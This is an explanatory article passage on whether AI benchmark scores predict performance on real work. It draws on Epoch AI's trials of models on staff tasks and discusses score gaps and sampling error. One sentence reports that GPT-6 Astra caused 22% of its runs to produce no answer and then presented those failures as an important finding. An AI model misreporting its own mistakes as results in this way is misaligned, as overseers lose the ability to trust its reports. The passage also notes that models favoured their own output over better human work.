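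SWE-Bench Pro is a single benchmark, so Hua's study doesn't directly test combined scores. But even an accurate combined score has the same limitation, because if two models can both do the tasks a person gives them, the stronger one is unlikely to do much better on those tasks.

### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. In the first round, from October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of requirements for a human employee's work that the model's output meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

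A score of 65% still means a failed task, because someone has to find and correct the mistakes, and the unmet requirements may be the hardest ones. In one experiment, Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

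*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

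The index matched the result in October, when two models with similar index scores did equally well at work, but it didn't reflect a large difference in performance in November. We would expect this if the job requires abilities that most benchmarks don't measure. It doesn't show that any single benchmark would have predicted performance better.

Chance may also have contributed. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then probably be real, but its true size could be between about 2 and 32 points. Six models are also too few to estimate how well the index predicts such work in general.

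All the tasks came from one research organization, and a company with different work might rank the models differently. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are ones that models still don't do well enough, so the average scores understate how much of the whole job models can do.
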